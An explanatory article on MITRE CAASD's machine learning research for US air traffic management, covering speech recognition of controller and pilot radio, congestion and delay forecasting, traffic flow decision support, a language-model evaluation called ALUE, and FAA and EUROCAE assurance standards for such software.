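# MITRE CAASD's Machine Learning Research for Air Traffic Management

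## What CAASD does and how air traffic software is approved

The Center for Advanced Aviation System Development (CAASD) is a research center run by the MITRE Corporation, an American non-profit, for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA regulates civil aviation in the United States and operates the country's air traffic control, so it is both CAASD's sponsor and the main user of its work. Mostly between 2015 and 2023, CAASD published experiments with machine learning on three air traffic tasks: recognizing what controllers and pilots say over the radio, predicting congestion and delay at airports, and recommending how to manage traffic flow when bad weather cuts capacity. A prototype that does well in an experiment must still go through an approval process before people can rely on it at work, and that process was designed for software that engineers write line by line.

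According to Aerospace America, the magazine of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, MITRE began working on aviation in the late 1950s, and its work came to include standards for the collision warning system that airliners carry and the first automated tools for managing traffic around storms. CAASD was chartered in 1990, with MITRE as its operator. MITRE's fact sheet *Shaping the Future of Aerospace* (2025) describes the company as an independent partner of the FAA, which is fair if "independent" means free of commercial interests, though the funding still comes from the government.

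CAASD makes prototypes because it is a federally funded research and development center, one of six that MITRE operates. Such centers give federal agencies data and engineering advice and do not compete commercially. "We don't build products," the MITRE engineer Lesley Weitz told a conference audience. CAASD can show whether an idea works, and the FAA then decides what to put into service and whom to pay for it.

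The FAA has recently been paying vendors for traffic flow software. *FAA awards software and AI contract* (Graham, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the agency awarded Air Space Intelligence a contract for a system that is to become "the new technological backbone" of its national Command Center. The company is also working with Thales and Palantir on an FAA project called SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace Routing Trajectories). Airports in the Washington area were the first to deploy that tool, according to *DC-area airports first to deploy AI tool for airspace management* (Graham, 2026). A CAASD paper is evidence of what a method can do, and the FAA may use it to judge a vendor's offer, but it is a poor guide to what software control rooms use today.

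### Controllers and traffic managers

Air traffic control includes two jobs. A controller keeps aircraft safely apart and gives instructions to pilots, thinking a few minutes ahead. A traffic manager balances the number of flights against the capacity of airports and airspace, usually hours ahead. When a thunderstorm is forecast near a busy airport, the traffic manager has to judge how many flights the airport will be able to land at five o'clock. When the storm arrives, the controller turns one flight around a cloud, slows another behind it and tells a third to wait.

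*Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Flow Management Decision Support* (Taylor, Vargo and colleagues, 2021), a CAASD paper, uses a capacity for Atlanta of 33 arrivals per 15 minutes in good visibility and 24 in the worst. Suppose airlines have scheduled 30 arrivals per 15 minutes for two hours, and a storm limits the airport to 24 throughout. The queue grows by six aircraft every 15 minutes and reaches 48 after two hours, and the last of them lands half an hour later. Controllers can keep those aircraft apart, but they cannot add runway capacity. The traffic manager's task is to prevent the queue from forming in the air.

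Traffic managers keep demand within capacity through traffic management initiatives, which delay or reroute flights. Two of these matter most for CAASD's research. The first, a ground delay program, holds flights at their departure airports because the destination cannot take them on time. The traffic manager chooses an arrival rate, a set of departure airports, a start time and a duration. Software then creates arrival slots at that rate and assigns them to flights in the order they were originally scheduled to arrive. It subtracts the flight time from the slot time to get each departure time, so a flight whose slot is 40 minutes after its scheduled arrival takes off 40 minutes late.

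Metering delays flights in the air by limiting how many may cross a given point in a given period. In the CAASD model of Atlanta, arrivals pass through four such points, each 40 kilometers from the airport, and each point can have its own limit.

Traffic managers often have to decide whether to start a ground delay program before anyone can predict where a storm will go, because the program has to begin before the flights depart. If they start one and the storm misses, passengers have waited at the gate unnecessarily and landing slots go unused. If they wait for a better forecast, many of the flights will already be airborne and can only be metered, held or diverted. Taylor and colleagues describe the work as driven by experience, with few tools to support the decision.

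### The machine learning that matters here

Programmers write the rules of conventional software, but a machine learning model gets its behavior from examples, called training data. These might be several years of records from one airport, with the forecasts, the schedules and the delays that followed. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs are close to what happened.

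A model can closely match the records it was trained on by memorizing them, so developers keep back some records, called held-out test data, and score the model only on those. Flights on the same stormy afternoon resemble one another, so if half of that afternoon goes into training and half into the test, the score will be too high. Holding out whole days is fairer, and holding out a later year is fairer still, because people would use the tool on flights that come after its training data.

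Many models produce a probability, and somebody then has to pick the alert threshold, the probability above which a warning appears on a screen. Lowering the threshold reduces missed alerts (trouble came and there was no warning) and adds false alerts (a warning came and nothing was wrong). Take an invented case of 1,000 hours at an airport, 50 of them congested:

| Alert threshold | Correct alerts | Missed alerts | False alerts | Share of hours classified correctly |
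|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 30 | 20 | 10 | 97% |
| Low | 45 | 5 | 90 | 90.5% |
| No alerts at all | 0 | 50 | 0 | 95% |

A tool that never gives a warning scores higher in the last column than the one that catches 45 of the 50 congested hours, so accuracy alone is close to useless when the event is rare. At the low threshold, however, two out of three warnings are false, and people soon learn to ignore a screen like that. The best row depends on how much harm missed and false alerts cause, which training can't determine.

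### Assurance in proportion to harm

Assurance is the evidence and procedures that justify relying on a system for a stated use. For air traffic software on the ground, the main reference is DO-278A, published by the American aviation standards body RTCA. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, issues the same standard as ED-109A. Engineers first work out what could happen if the software failed or gave a wrong output, then use the severity of that outcome to assign one of six assurance levels, from AL 1 for failures that could be catastrophic to AL 6 for failures with no effect on safety. Stricter levels require the software to meet more objectives and undergo more checking by people who did not write the code. The standard is still in active use, and EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) includes work on a supplement to it for commercial and open-source software.

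Much of the evidence consists of tracing each requirement to a piece of design, each piece of design to lines of code, and each of these to a test. If the requirement is a warning whenever a landing aircraft is heading for an occupied runway, a reviewer can find the lines that produce the warning. A neural network has no such lines. The FAA explains in its July 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* that a large network may contain thousands of weights doing basic arithmetic, and that nobody can trace any one of them to a requirement.

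The FAA's roadmap concerns aircraft and excludes AI for using airspace efficiently, so it does not govern congestion forecasts or flow management tools. It is still the best public indication of how the agency thinks about the problem, and its most useful idea applies unchanged to ground systems.

The FAA distinguishes between learned AI and learning AI. Developers train a learned model and stop changing it before it enters service, so the version they test is the version in use. If they retrain it on new data, the new version needs assurance again. A learning model keeps changing while in service, so no one can qualify each version, and the evidence would have to cover the learning process itself. The FAA expected that methods for assuring learned AI in highly critical uses might be possible in three to five years. It treated learning AI as a lower-priority research topic.

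A fixed model slowly goes out of date as airports change their procedures and airlines change their schedules. Developers can retrain it only as often as they have the resources to assure the result. The FAA advises starting with uses where a failure would do little harm, gaining experience there, and then moving to higher-risk uses. The agency also insists on treating AI as a tool, with the designer answerable for what it does.

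ARP6983/ED-324, a guideline that EUROCAE and the engineering standards body SAE International have been drafting together, does cover ground systems. Their joint committee has existed since 2019. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee's presentation to an FAA meeting in August 2025, describes a deliberately narrow first issue. It covers only models that learn from examples with known answers and do not change once in use. For ground software, it goes no stricter than AL 3, so developers cannot use it if the safety assessment calls for a stricter level.

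The old standards rely on tracing, but the draft has developers draw a boundary around the model and its data processing, treat everything inside as one unit, and set requirements for that unit's performance and data. The committee equates safety in machine learning with performance at thresholds and an accepted amount of error, so the choice of threshold is part of the safety case. A congestion alert that a traffic manager can overrule would probably fall within the AL 3 limit, but software that a controller relies on to know that a runway is clear might well exceed it.

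Publication of the guideline has been delayed several times. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and in August 2025 the committee was aiming for June 2026. EUROCAE's annual report later gave a target of the third quarter of 2026. In late October 2026, the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, still listed the document as a draft, with a target of December 31, 2026. The European regulator has already cited the draft in its own proposal on AI assurance, so the guideline will probably be influential once it is published. CAASD's flow management agent uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward, but the guideline won't cover these methods until a later issue. A report on what the guideline lacks in that area is due in June 2027.

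MITRE has also published its own assurance process, which is company-wide and not specific to CAASD. *AI Assurance* (Robbins, Eris et al., 2024) sets out four steps: discover what needs assuring, characterize and rank the risks, evaluate them, and manage them. The results go into a plan that the people responsible update for as long as the system is in use.

### Whether flow management is safety-critical

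Traffic flow management looks like a good place to start if the sensible course is to begin where failures do little harm. Taylor and colleagues made this case for CAASD in 2021, arguing that traffic managers have few decision tools and that years of earlier research had not produced a satisfactory one. Above all, flow management is "not a safety-critical operation", because controllers provide the separation between aircraft. A bad plan wastes time and fuel, but a controller can still prevent an accident.

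The FAA's vendors now reason in the same way. In *How the FAA wants to use artificial intelligence* (Ogozalek and Pawlyk, 2026), one participant in SMART said that the project does not focus on "safety critical functions", and two of the three vendors said that controllers would keep making the second-by-second decisions. The FAA's own description of SMART, as Graham reported it, fits this reasoning a little less well, because the tool is meant to predict traffic flows and identify "potential conflicts before they occur". In air traffic control, a conflict normally means two aircraft on course to come too close, though the agency may have meant scheduling clashes.

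The weak point of the argument is that the controller's capacity is also limited. If a plan sets the arrival rate too high, it sends more aircraft into the storm than the airport can land, and controllers have to hold, turn and re-sequence the surplus flights while also keeping them apart. The scoring in the 2021 paper partly reflects this. Its heaviest penalty is for flights that controllers have to delay by more than half an hour, because they may need to divert. But it counts this as disruption and doesn't include workload as a separate risk.

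The January 29, 2025 collision between an airliner and an Army helicopter near Reagan National Airport in Washington suggests that it should. All 67 people aboard the two aircraft died. In *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, put the main blame on a helicopter route close to a runway approach and on too much reliance on pilots seeing and avoiding each other. Among the contributing factors, it named an "unsustainable airport arrival rate" which, together with growing traffic and airline scheduling, regularly strained the tower's staff and "degraded safety over time". The NTSB recommended that the FAA reassess that rate and make full use of its time-based flow management system in the area.

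The accident shows that the number of aircraft sent to an airport affects safety even with controllers in place, and a ground delay program sets that number. It does not show that a flow management tool would have been dangerous, because AI played no part and the rate in question was a standing feature of the airport, whereas a ground delay program lasts for an afternoon. Aviation's severity scales already include effects of this kind. For aircraft systems, a slight increase in the crew's workload counts as a minor failure condition and a significant increase as a major one. By analogy, a flow management tool belongs on the scale, near the bottom.

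CAASD's argument still holds in that weaker form, but the FAA would have to check whether a recommended plan can ever exceed what the controllers on duty can handle. It could do so without understanding the model. The FAA's roadmap includes research on runtime assurance, in which separate software monitors a system's output and keeps it within a preset limit. For a flow management tool, the limit could be a maximum arrival rate set by people who know the tower and its staffing.

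## Recognizing what controllers and pilots say

Controllers nearly always radio an instruction before the aircraft moves, so software that recognizes the instruction could warn of a mistake earlier than a system that tracks aircraft positions. CAASD tried to use that lead time for live warnings, and later applied the same methods to recordings.

Commercial speech recognizers come with models of ordinary conversation, which fit radio speech poorly. Controllers talk fast and run their words together. In recordings from Washington Dulles airport, Chen and Kopald (2015), in *The Closed Runway Operation Prevention Device*, found "cleared to land" shortened to "clea da lan" or even "cland". Tower audio equipment alters the sound, regions have their own expressions, and controllers depart from the official wording. Numbers cause the most trouble because a transmission is full of them. "One two"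 can belong to a call sign (the name an aircraft uses on the radio), a speed, a wind report or a runway. The official wording helps a little because it reserves a few phrases for takeoff and landing clearances.

The usual score for a recognizer is the word error rate, which is the number of words it gets wrong, omits or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. This rate doesn't reflect how much each error matters. Suppose a controller says, in an invented transmission of 15 words, "United two forty, wind three one zero at eight, runway three zero, cleared to land." A recognizer that garbles all six words of the wind report has a word error rate of 40%, but the landing clearance is intact. One that only mishears the "three" in the runway number as "two" has a rate under 7%, but its transcript clears the aircraft to land on a different runway.

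Chen and Kopald therefore scored intent detection, counting a transmission as correct if the system found both the clearance and its runway, even if it got other words wrong. Single digits matter in real incidents too. *Review of Automatic Speech Recognition Methodologies* (Achour, Salunke and colleagues, 2023), an FAA-sponsored report, summarizes a 2006 MITRE analysis in which about half of the voice communication errors involved one digit or letter, and a quarter to a third involved transposed digits or letters.

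### The closed-runway device at Dulles

A closed runway may have mowers, snowplows or a construction crew on it. Controllers keep a placard or paper strip in view to remind them of the closure, and some towers have surveillance systems that can warn of an aircraft heading for a closed runway. Those systems warn only once the aircraft's movement meets set criteria, which can be too late. CAASD built the Closed Runway Operation Prevention Device to warn when the controller finishes speaking.

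The device took controller audio from the tower's voice switch, and software split it into separate transmissions. A commercial recognizer called Loquendo turned each one into text. Software then searched the text for a clearance to land, take off or line up on a runway, and identified the runway. Alert logic checked whether tower staff had marked that runway closed on a small display. If they had, the device sounded an alarm over loudspeakers and showed a warning, and the controllers decided whether to act.

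CAASD tuned the recognizer on 12,834 transmissions that the FAA recorded at Dulles in spring 2013, holding out a sixth for testing. The team added one technique at a time and measured the result. In the table, true intent is the share of runway clearances that the system got right, and false intent is the share of other transmissions in which it wrongly detected one.

| Technique added | True intent | False intent |
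|---|---|---|
| Language models | Just under 70% | Over 50% |
| Pronunciation dictionary | 85% | 61% |
| Acoustic adaptation | 89% | 18% |
| Semantic interpretation | 95% | Under 17% |

Language models define which word sequences are likely. CAASD used two: a handwritten list of clearance and runway phrases, and a statistical model of how often words follow each other in the Dulles transcripts. The pronunciation dictionary added slurred pronunciations and treated whole phrases such as "cleared to land" as single words. With this dictionary, the system detected many more clearances, but it also produced more false detections.

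Acoustic adaptation reduced the false detections by adjusting the recognizer's model of speech sounds to the voices of the Dulles controllers and to their voice switch. Semantic interpretation determined which number was a runway and which runway belonged to the clearance, using the length of each phrase, its distance from other phrases, the recognizer's confidence and cues such as the word "runway". It did not improve the recognition of individual phrases.

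The field test took place in summer 2014, more than a year after the tuning recordings, which makes it the better evidence. People transcribed 125 hours of the audio, containing 13,804 transmissions, 5,822 of them with runway intent. The device got 92.70% of those right, or about 5,400. In 4.77% it found a clearance but had the wrong runway, the wrong type of clearance or both, and it missed the other 2.53%. Among the 7,982 transmissions without runway intent, it wrongly found a clearance in 9.67%, or about 770. These results leave out errors made in cutting the audio into transmissions, so the full process would have done somewhat worse.

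They also come from a setting that accepted every detection, no matter how uncertain. CAASD could have raised the confidence threshold to 0.3, which would have cut false intent to 3% and still caught at least 90% of the clearances, a good trade if false alerts are the main concern.

The device warns only about closed runways, so if it wrongly detects a clearance for an open runway, it gives no false alert. Some errors about real clearances are also harmless. Runways 12 and 30 at Dulles are the same strip of pavement, named from opposite ends. If the controller clears a flight for 30 and the device detects 12, the warning is still right when the strip is closed in both directions. The dangerous error is to hear a clearance for a closed runway as one for an open runway, because then the device gives no warning.

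The rate of false alerts in the tower would depend on which runway is closed. Many of the false detections occurred because the software mistook a 12 or a 30 in a call sign, radio frequency or altimeter setting for a runway. Most of those mistakes would set off alarms only if runway 12/30 were closed. Controllers very rarely clear an aircraft onto a closed runway, so nearly all alarms during a normal closure would be false even with a much better recognizer. Chen and Kopald gave no alert rate for the field test, and wrote that users would have to find the alert performance acceptable before the FAA put the device into service.

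### Checking read-backs at Kennedy

A pilot repeats a controller's instruction so that the controller can check it. Speech recognition could help check these read-backs, but this is harder than recognizing runway clearances because the software has to understand both people and know which aircraft each of them means. In *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition* by Chen, Kopald and colleagues (2017), CAASD tested how well it could do this with PocketSphinx, an open-source recognizer, on 6,659 transmissions from John F. Kennedy International Airport in New York.

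The team compared three acoustic models. A general model of American English had a word error rate of 29% for controllers and 61% for pilots. Adapting it to air traffic recordings lowered those rates to 16% and 37%, and a model trained from scratch on 127 hours of such recordings had error rates of 15% and 32%. As training data increased, the model trained from scratch kept improving, while the gains from adaptation tapered off.

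The software recognized instructions more accurately than its word error rates would suggest. With the best model, it fully recognized 96% of controllers' instructions to hold short (to stop before a runway or taxiway) and 88% of pilots' read-backs. It did much worse on call signs, recognizing 79% of those spoken by controllers and 63% of those spoken by pilots, usually because it got one or two digits wrong. Pilots' speech is harder to recognize partly because they often repeat only the runway or taxiway.

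When a call sign is bad, software can use the order of the conversation to match a pilot to an instruction. When a pilot spoke immediately after an instruction, it was the right pilot over 99% of the time. But pilots sometimes accept instructions meant for other aircraft, and a system that matches by timing alone would miss those mistakes.

The software also needs a rule for what counts as an error, and comparing the words won't do. CAASD went through 150 conversations between Kennedy ground controllers and pilots to see which differences the controllers let pass:

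- Pilots could repeat the parts of an instruction in any order.
- They could drop "left" or "right" from a taxi instruction.
- They could shorten their call sign or leave it out.
- They could acknowledge a change of radio frequency with "See ya", but controllers corrected a wrong frequency.
- They could acknowledge a runway crossing loosely, without repeating all of it.

Pilots, however, almost always repeated hold-short instructions correctly, and FAA rules specifically require controllers to obtain the read-back. Controllers corrected a mismatched read-back in only three of the 150 conversations. In one, a pilot cleared to cross runway "three one left" reversed the digits and read back "one three left" twice.

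CAASD then simulated alerts for instructions to hold short of a runway, using a strict rule that the pilot must repeat both "hold short" and the runway. Pilots read back 199 of the 220 instructions completely, but the software would have given false alerts on 18 of those because it failed to recognize part of the reply. In the other 21 cases, the pilot left out "hold short", the runway or both. The software would have caught 19 of these and missed two. Because there were only 21 such cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 30%.

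Of the 37 alerts, 19 would have been correct, but that ratio depends on a rule under which nearly one read-back in ten warrants an alert. The CAASD team thought this was too many for a working tower, even with perfect recognition. Studies of tower communications in the 1990s found errors in at most 1% of read-backs. If 10 of 1,000 read-backs were wrong, the software would give false alerts on 9% (18/199) of the 990 correct ones, or about 90 false alerts alongside at most 10 true ones.

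The controllers CAASD consulted liked the idea of delaying the alert to see whether the controller corrects the mistake first. The delay would remove unnecessary alerts about errors that controllers catch themselves, which were about 60% of read-back errors in the 1990s studies. That would leave about four useful alerts in the example. The 90 false alerts would remain, because a controller has no reason to correct a read-back that was right. Even without the delay, the false alert rate would have to fall from 9% to about 1% for half the alerts to be true at a 1% error rate.

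The benefit is also hard to measure. Chen and colleagues used those older error rates and six years of incident records to estimate that one runway incursion (an aircraft, vehicle or person on a runway without permission) occurs for every 407,000 read-back errors. At that rate, a trial at a single tower could run for years without showing that the tool had prevented an incursion. The low rate doesn't settle whether the tool is worthwhile, because one incursion can kill hundreds of people.

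### Analyzing recorded speech

Recordings are easier to work with than live audio because nobody has to react to a false alert, the software can use what happened later in the flight, and an analyst who wants a count can tolerate some errors. *Characterizing National Airspace System Operations Using Automated Voice Data Processing* (Chen, Kopald and colleagues, 2019) described a system that took in audio from 129 FAA facilities, which together recorded more than 200,000 hours a month, excluding silences.

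The recordings didn't mark where a transmission began or who was speaking, so the software had to determine both, and was right about 85 to 90% of the time. A neural network trained on about 500 hours of speech then transcribed the transmissions, with 85 to 91% of the words correct. To identify the aircraft, the software compared the call sign in the text with a list of flights in that controller's airspace. If the text had "Delta 2005" and the only close match was Delta 2105, it chose that one. This gave the right call sign in 85% of controllers' transmissions and 70% of pilots'. The software then extracted the instruction and attached it to the flight's radar track.

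The FAA wanted to know which approach procedures pilots were using, partly to decide which ones to keep maintaining. Radar data often can't settle this, because different procedures can follow nearly the same path. Voice data showed that in one month of 2017, controllers cleared more than 3,000 flights for a visual approach to runway 19 at Reagan National. Just under 1,000 of those flew so close to the path of a satellite-based procedure that the radar analysis counted them as using it. Controllers had cleared only about 500 flights for that procedure, so the radar count was roughly three times the actual number. For runway 22L at Chicago Midway, the radar count was within 10 to 15% of the count from voice data, which showed that radar analysis was good enough there.

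The method assumes that pilots fly the approach they are cleared for. In most of the regions studied, the software also found no approach clearance for up to about 20% of arrivals. Private and other general aviation flights made up 23% of these arrivals but only 13% of all flights, so counts of how often small aircraft use a procedure would be less reliable than counts for airliners.

### What has happened since

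Work on the closed-runway device ran from 2012 to 2017, according to *Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding of ATC Voice Communications* (Kopald, 2021). Larger collections of speech then let CAASD use deep neural networks, which needed less tuning for each airport. By 2021 the system for recordings was transcribing over two million hours of audio a year. CAASD was also using it to find pilots' weather reports, which required distinguishing pilots who report a smooth ride from those who ask for one.

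For live use, CAASD worked on detecting aircraft about to land on the wrong surface. The software compares the runway in the controller's clearance with the one the aircraft appears to be approaching, based on radar data. It therefore needs the correct call sign, which the closed-runway device did not. Achour and colleagues report that this research produced few false alerts but a "concerning" rate of missed ones. They also note that in 2018 the FAA had not planned a date for deciding whether to buy live speech recognition.

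CAASD has since begun applying language processing to voice communications at the FAA's Command Center, as Aerospace America reported. The center holds a planning teleconference every two hours, in which traffic managers and others discuss weather and constraints and agree on traffic management initiatives. Transcripts of those calls could preserve both the decisions and the reasons for them. NASA has worked separately on the same problem. *Enhancing Air Traffic Control Planning with Automatic Speech Recognition* (Clarke, Tao and Kalyanam, 2024) reports a word error rate of 6.82% with 20 hours of transcribed calls.

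Error rates for radio speech depend heavily on the recordings. *ASTRA* (2026), a paper on controller training, cites 2024 results in which a version of OpenAI's Whisper recognizer tuned to air traffic speech had an error rate of 1.19% on clean simulated speech and 16.74% on real radio. The winning team in a 2018 Airbus competition had already reached 6 to 8% on different recordings. None of these figures can be compared directly with CAASD's 15% and 32% at Kennedy, and a vendor who quotes an error rate near 1% probably didn't measure it on real radio traffic.

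Newer research largely agrees with CAASD's objection to word error rates. *AIRHILT* (2025) argues that the measure does not capture how recognition errors affect pilots and controllers in critical events. For *ATCCaps* (2026), Li, Song and colleagues labeled 203 hours of radio speech by call sign, because a good overall score can hide errors in the call signs. *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control* (2026) weights mistakes by their consequences, using licensed controllers' judgments of risk, whereas the Dulles scoring counted every missed clearance equally. Researchers are also still working on read-back checking, for which *SCOPE* (2026) proposes a language model.

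No public source shows controllers using a CAASD speech tool in live operations. In early 2024, MITRE told FedScoop that it was handing over its prototype for analyzing controller and pilot speech to the FAA for "potential operational implementation" (*MITRE researched air traffic language AI tool for FAA, documents show*). Fox News reported in 2025 that controllers were not using AI or machine learning. The U.S. Department of Transportation's strategy for fiscal years 2026 and 2027, *Part I-AI Use Case Strategic Alignment*, includes a project called VTACT to transcribe recorded radio calls across the national airspace. VTACT resembles CAASD's system for recordings, but the strategy does not mention MITRE. The project's stated purpose is to find trends, and the strategy does not mention live warnings.

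### Testing language models on aviation text

Once speech is text, a large language model can summarize it or answer questions about it. CAASD tried this briefly with ChatGPT in 2023 and called the results "surprisingly good", according to FedScoop. In September 2025, MITRE (2025) and the FAA announced a more systematic test, the Aerospace Language Understanding Evaluation (ALUE). Airlines, universities and others can download it, run it on their own computers and use their own data.

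The documentation for MITRE's *ALUE* describes four kinds of task. A model answers multiple-choice questions, including some from an aviation knowledge exam. It also summarizes reports, finds the passage in a text that answers a question, and searches a set of documents to answer questions. MITRE plans harder tasks, such as reading airspace boundaries off a chart or finding the correct flap and thrust settings in an aircraft manual.

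For search, ALUE measures how many of the relevant passages appear among the first few results. For short answers, it can use token F1, which is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the model's words that occur in the reference answer and R is the share of the reference answer's words that the model gave. In its usual form, this score ignores word order. If the right answer is "cross runway three one left" and the model gives "cross runway one three left", P and R are both 1 and the model gets a perfect score, even though it made the same mistake that the Kennedy controller had to correct twice.

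ALUE uses another language model to grade longer answers. This model assesses whether an answer is correct and whether the source documents support it, partly by splitting the answer into separate claims. This can catch errors that word matching misses, but the grading model can be wrong, so someone has to compare a sample of its grades with those of aviation experts.

MITRE's announcement and documentation give no scores for any model. The nearest comparison is a separate test of aviation operational knowledge in *Pre-Flight* (Brooker and Hughes, 2026), where the best model scored 82.7%, against an informal expert reference of about 95%. Newer models may well close that gap, but a high score would still show only that a model can answer similar written questions. ALUE contains no noisy radio calls and does not measure how many false alerts a controller would get in an hour. MITRE calls it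 a "starting point" for assurance, which seems right. The FAA could use it to rule out weak models, but would then have to test the rest on real transmissions, with read-back errors as rare as in a working tower.

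## Predicting airport congestion and delay

Congestion on an airport's taxiways builds up slowly enough for a forecast to be useful. LaGuardia in New York is especially prone to congestion because it has little tarmac. If visibility worsens and departing aircraft take longer and longer to get off the ground, the taxiways can fill up until neither arrivals nor departures can move.

*Airport Taxi Time Prediction and Alerting* (Vargo, Tien and Jafari, 2021) describes a CAASD model that tries to give early warning of airport congestion. It predicts whether an airport's average taxi-out time, the time a departing aircraft takes from leaving the gate to taking off, will exceed a set limit within the next hour.

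Earlier researchers had predicted each flight's taxi-out time, which helps with scheduling. CAASD predicted the average instead, because a traffic manager can't tell from a list of individual times whether congestion is getting worse across the airport. A flight-by-flight model also covers only aircraft that are already taxiing, while the next hour's congestion depends partly on arrivals that have yet to land. Vargo and colleagues add, plausibly but without testing it, that a model trained on the average will predict it more accurately than one that combines predictions for individual flights.

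An hour's warning gives the traffic manager time to meter flights already in the air and hold short-haul flights at their departure airports. Fewer aircraft then land, so the airport has time to clear its departure queue.

### How the taxi-out model works

Major airports have surface radar that tracks every aircraft on the ground, and the FAA distributes the positions in a live data feed. CAASD turned these positions into images. It laid a grid over the airport, 20 cells by 33 at LaGuardia, and made one image per minute. Each image has six channels, or layers of numbers. Three show whether a cell contains an arriving aircraft, how fast it is moving and how long it has been taxiing. The other three give the same information for departures. The model receives the latest 30 images, which cover the past half hour.

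The film is processed by a convolutional neural network, which slides a small window across an image and applies the same weights at every position, so it can recognize a learned pattern, such as a line of slow aircraft, anywhere on the grid. In this model the window also slides through time. Engineers don't have to specify which runways are in use or where queues form, because the network can infer this from the images. Earlier models that used surface radar needed a detailed description of each airport, which someone had to update whenever the airport changed its operations.

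A smaller convolutional network processes statistics for the same 30 minutes, including average taxi times, the number of landings and takeoffs since the top of the hour, and the expected demand for the current hour and the next two. The model joins the outputs of both networks and passes them through further layers to estimate the probability that the average will exceed the limit.

Finally, CAASD used XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, to train another model on an intermediate output of the joined network. CAASD wanted the model to perform well across a range of alert thresholds, so that each airport could choose its own balance between missed and false alerts.

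The data covered 2015 to 2019 at Newark, Kennedy, LaGuardia and Philadelphia. CAASD took a sample every ten minutes, which gave 130,000 to 170,000 samples per airport. Those totals overstate the evidence, because neighboring samples share 20 of their 30 minutes of input and 50 of the 60 minutes in which congestion could occur. The team kept the samples in chronological order, trained the network on the first 60%, used the next 20% to decide when to stop training, and tested it on the last 20%, which covered roughly 2019.

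### What 80% means in practice

At LaGuardia, the model flagged about 80% of the periods in which the average exceeded the limit (the true-positive rate) and raised no alert in about 80% of the other periods (the true-negative rate). A traffic manager can trust an alert more when congestion is more common. The table applies those rates to 1,000 periods at two assumed frequencies of congestion.

| Share of periods congested | Correct alerts | Missed alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
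|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 20 | 180 | 31% |
| 30% | 240 | 60 | 140 | 63% |

If congestion is uncommon, more than two in three alerts are false. On a stormy summer afternoon, when congestion is more common, the same model's alerts would be much more likely to be correct. With a prediction every ten minutes, 1,000 periods is about a week, so the first row means about 26 false alerts a day. Many of these would be consecutive, however, and a traffic manager might experience several in a row as a single false alarm.

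The 80% figures come from an alert threshold at which the rates of false and missed alerts are roughly equal. CAASD chose this threshold for the paper and recommended that traffic managers help set the one for actual use. A false alert may delay arriving flights unnecessarily, and a missed alert may lead to gridlock.

Vargo and colleagues compared the model only with random guessing. Long taxi times tend to persist, so a simple rule, such as warning when the current average is already close to the limit, might also do quite well. They don't report how much the network improves on such a rule, or give separate results for periods when the average was still below the limit, when a warning is most useful.

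The model also had no weather data, so it could detect a storm only through its effect on traffic or through changes in expected demand. The team planned to add data on weather and on restrictions elsewhere in the airspace that stop flights from leaving.

### Explaining a prediction with heatmaps

CAASD used Grad-CAM to show traffic managers what the image network was responding to. Grad-CAM works backward from the network's output to calculate which parts of the image did most to raise the score for a given answer, then displays them as a heatmap.

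The paper shows three examples from LaGuardia. In one, departures are waiting near the end of runway 13, and the heatmap is brightest there. In another, departures are spread along the taxiways, and so is the bright area. In the last, the wind has changed and flights are leaving from runway 31, the opposite end of the same strip. The bright area has moved there too. Vargo and colleagues conclude that the network is not fixed on one region or on an unintended input.

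Three images can't establish that. They do rule out one crude failure, in which the network relies on the same spot whatever the traffic. But a bright area over the queue at runway 13 could mean that the network is responding to the length of the queue, or that it has learned that LaGuardia tends to use that runway on bad days. A better check would be to remove aircraft from the queue in the image and see whether the predicted probability falls.

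The heatmap also leaves out the demand and taxi-time statistics, which may have driven the prediction, and the XGBoost model that triggers the final alert. A traffic manager could see a convincing bright patch over a line of aircraft when the alert came mainly from a high average taxi time.

### Forecasting delay and demand

Delays spread from one airport to another because an aircraft that arrives late often leaves late. In *Multi-Airport Delay Prediction with Transformers*, Wang, Tien and Chou (2021) therefore predicted arrival and departure delays at several airports at once, up to four hours ahead. They used a Temporal Fusion Transformer, a neural network that combines past observations with information known in advance, such as the time of day. The network also estimates how much each input contributes to the forecast.

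Weather maps contain far more numbers than the other inputs, so the MITRE team first trained a separate network to compress them, using unlabeled maps. Wang and colleagues call the accuracy of the delay forecasts satisfactory. Later researchers took up the approach. *Airport Delay Prediction with Temporal Fusion Transformers* (2024) applies the same kind of model to arrival delays at the 30 busiest US airports, in 15-minute steps.

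MITRE also forecast departure demand, meaning the number of intended departures in a given 15 minutes. Airlines publish their schedules months ahead, but private and business flights are less predictable and can surge around a big sports event. MITRE's mobile app Pacer showed pilots of these flights the predicted demand at an airport. According to MITRE's *Pacer User Guide* (2019), the app marked each time slot green, yellow or red, and pilots could submit the time they intended to leave. Those submissions improved the forecast.

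Pacer's first forecasts used handwritten rules and were not accurate enough. In *Deep Learning for Flight Demand Forecasting*, Wang, Mykityshyn and colleagues (2020) tried to improve on them with sequence-to-sequence networks, which were developed for machine translation and turn one series of values into another. Some versions used attention, which lets the network use any part of the input series at each step. The team trained the models on Las Vegas traffic from 2019 and tested them on traffic from January 2020. In the table, mean squared error is the average of the squared errors, which gives large errors more weight. The average error is in aircraft per 15 minutes.

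| Model | Data | Mean squared error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression (past demand only) | Daily | 8.91 | 2.3 |
| Linear regression | Daily | 7.63 | 2.1 |
| Sequence-to-sequence | Daily | 6.53 | 1.8 |
| Sequence-to-sequence with attention | Daily | 6.27 | 1.8 |
| Sequence-to-sequence with attention | Daily and live | 5.49 | 1.7 |

The best model reduced mean squared error from 8.91 with autoregression to 5.49, a reduction of 38%. The paper gives the reduction as 62%, which is how much larger the autoregression error was than the best model's.

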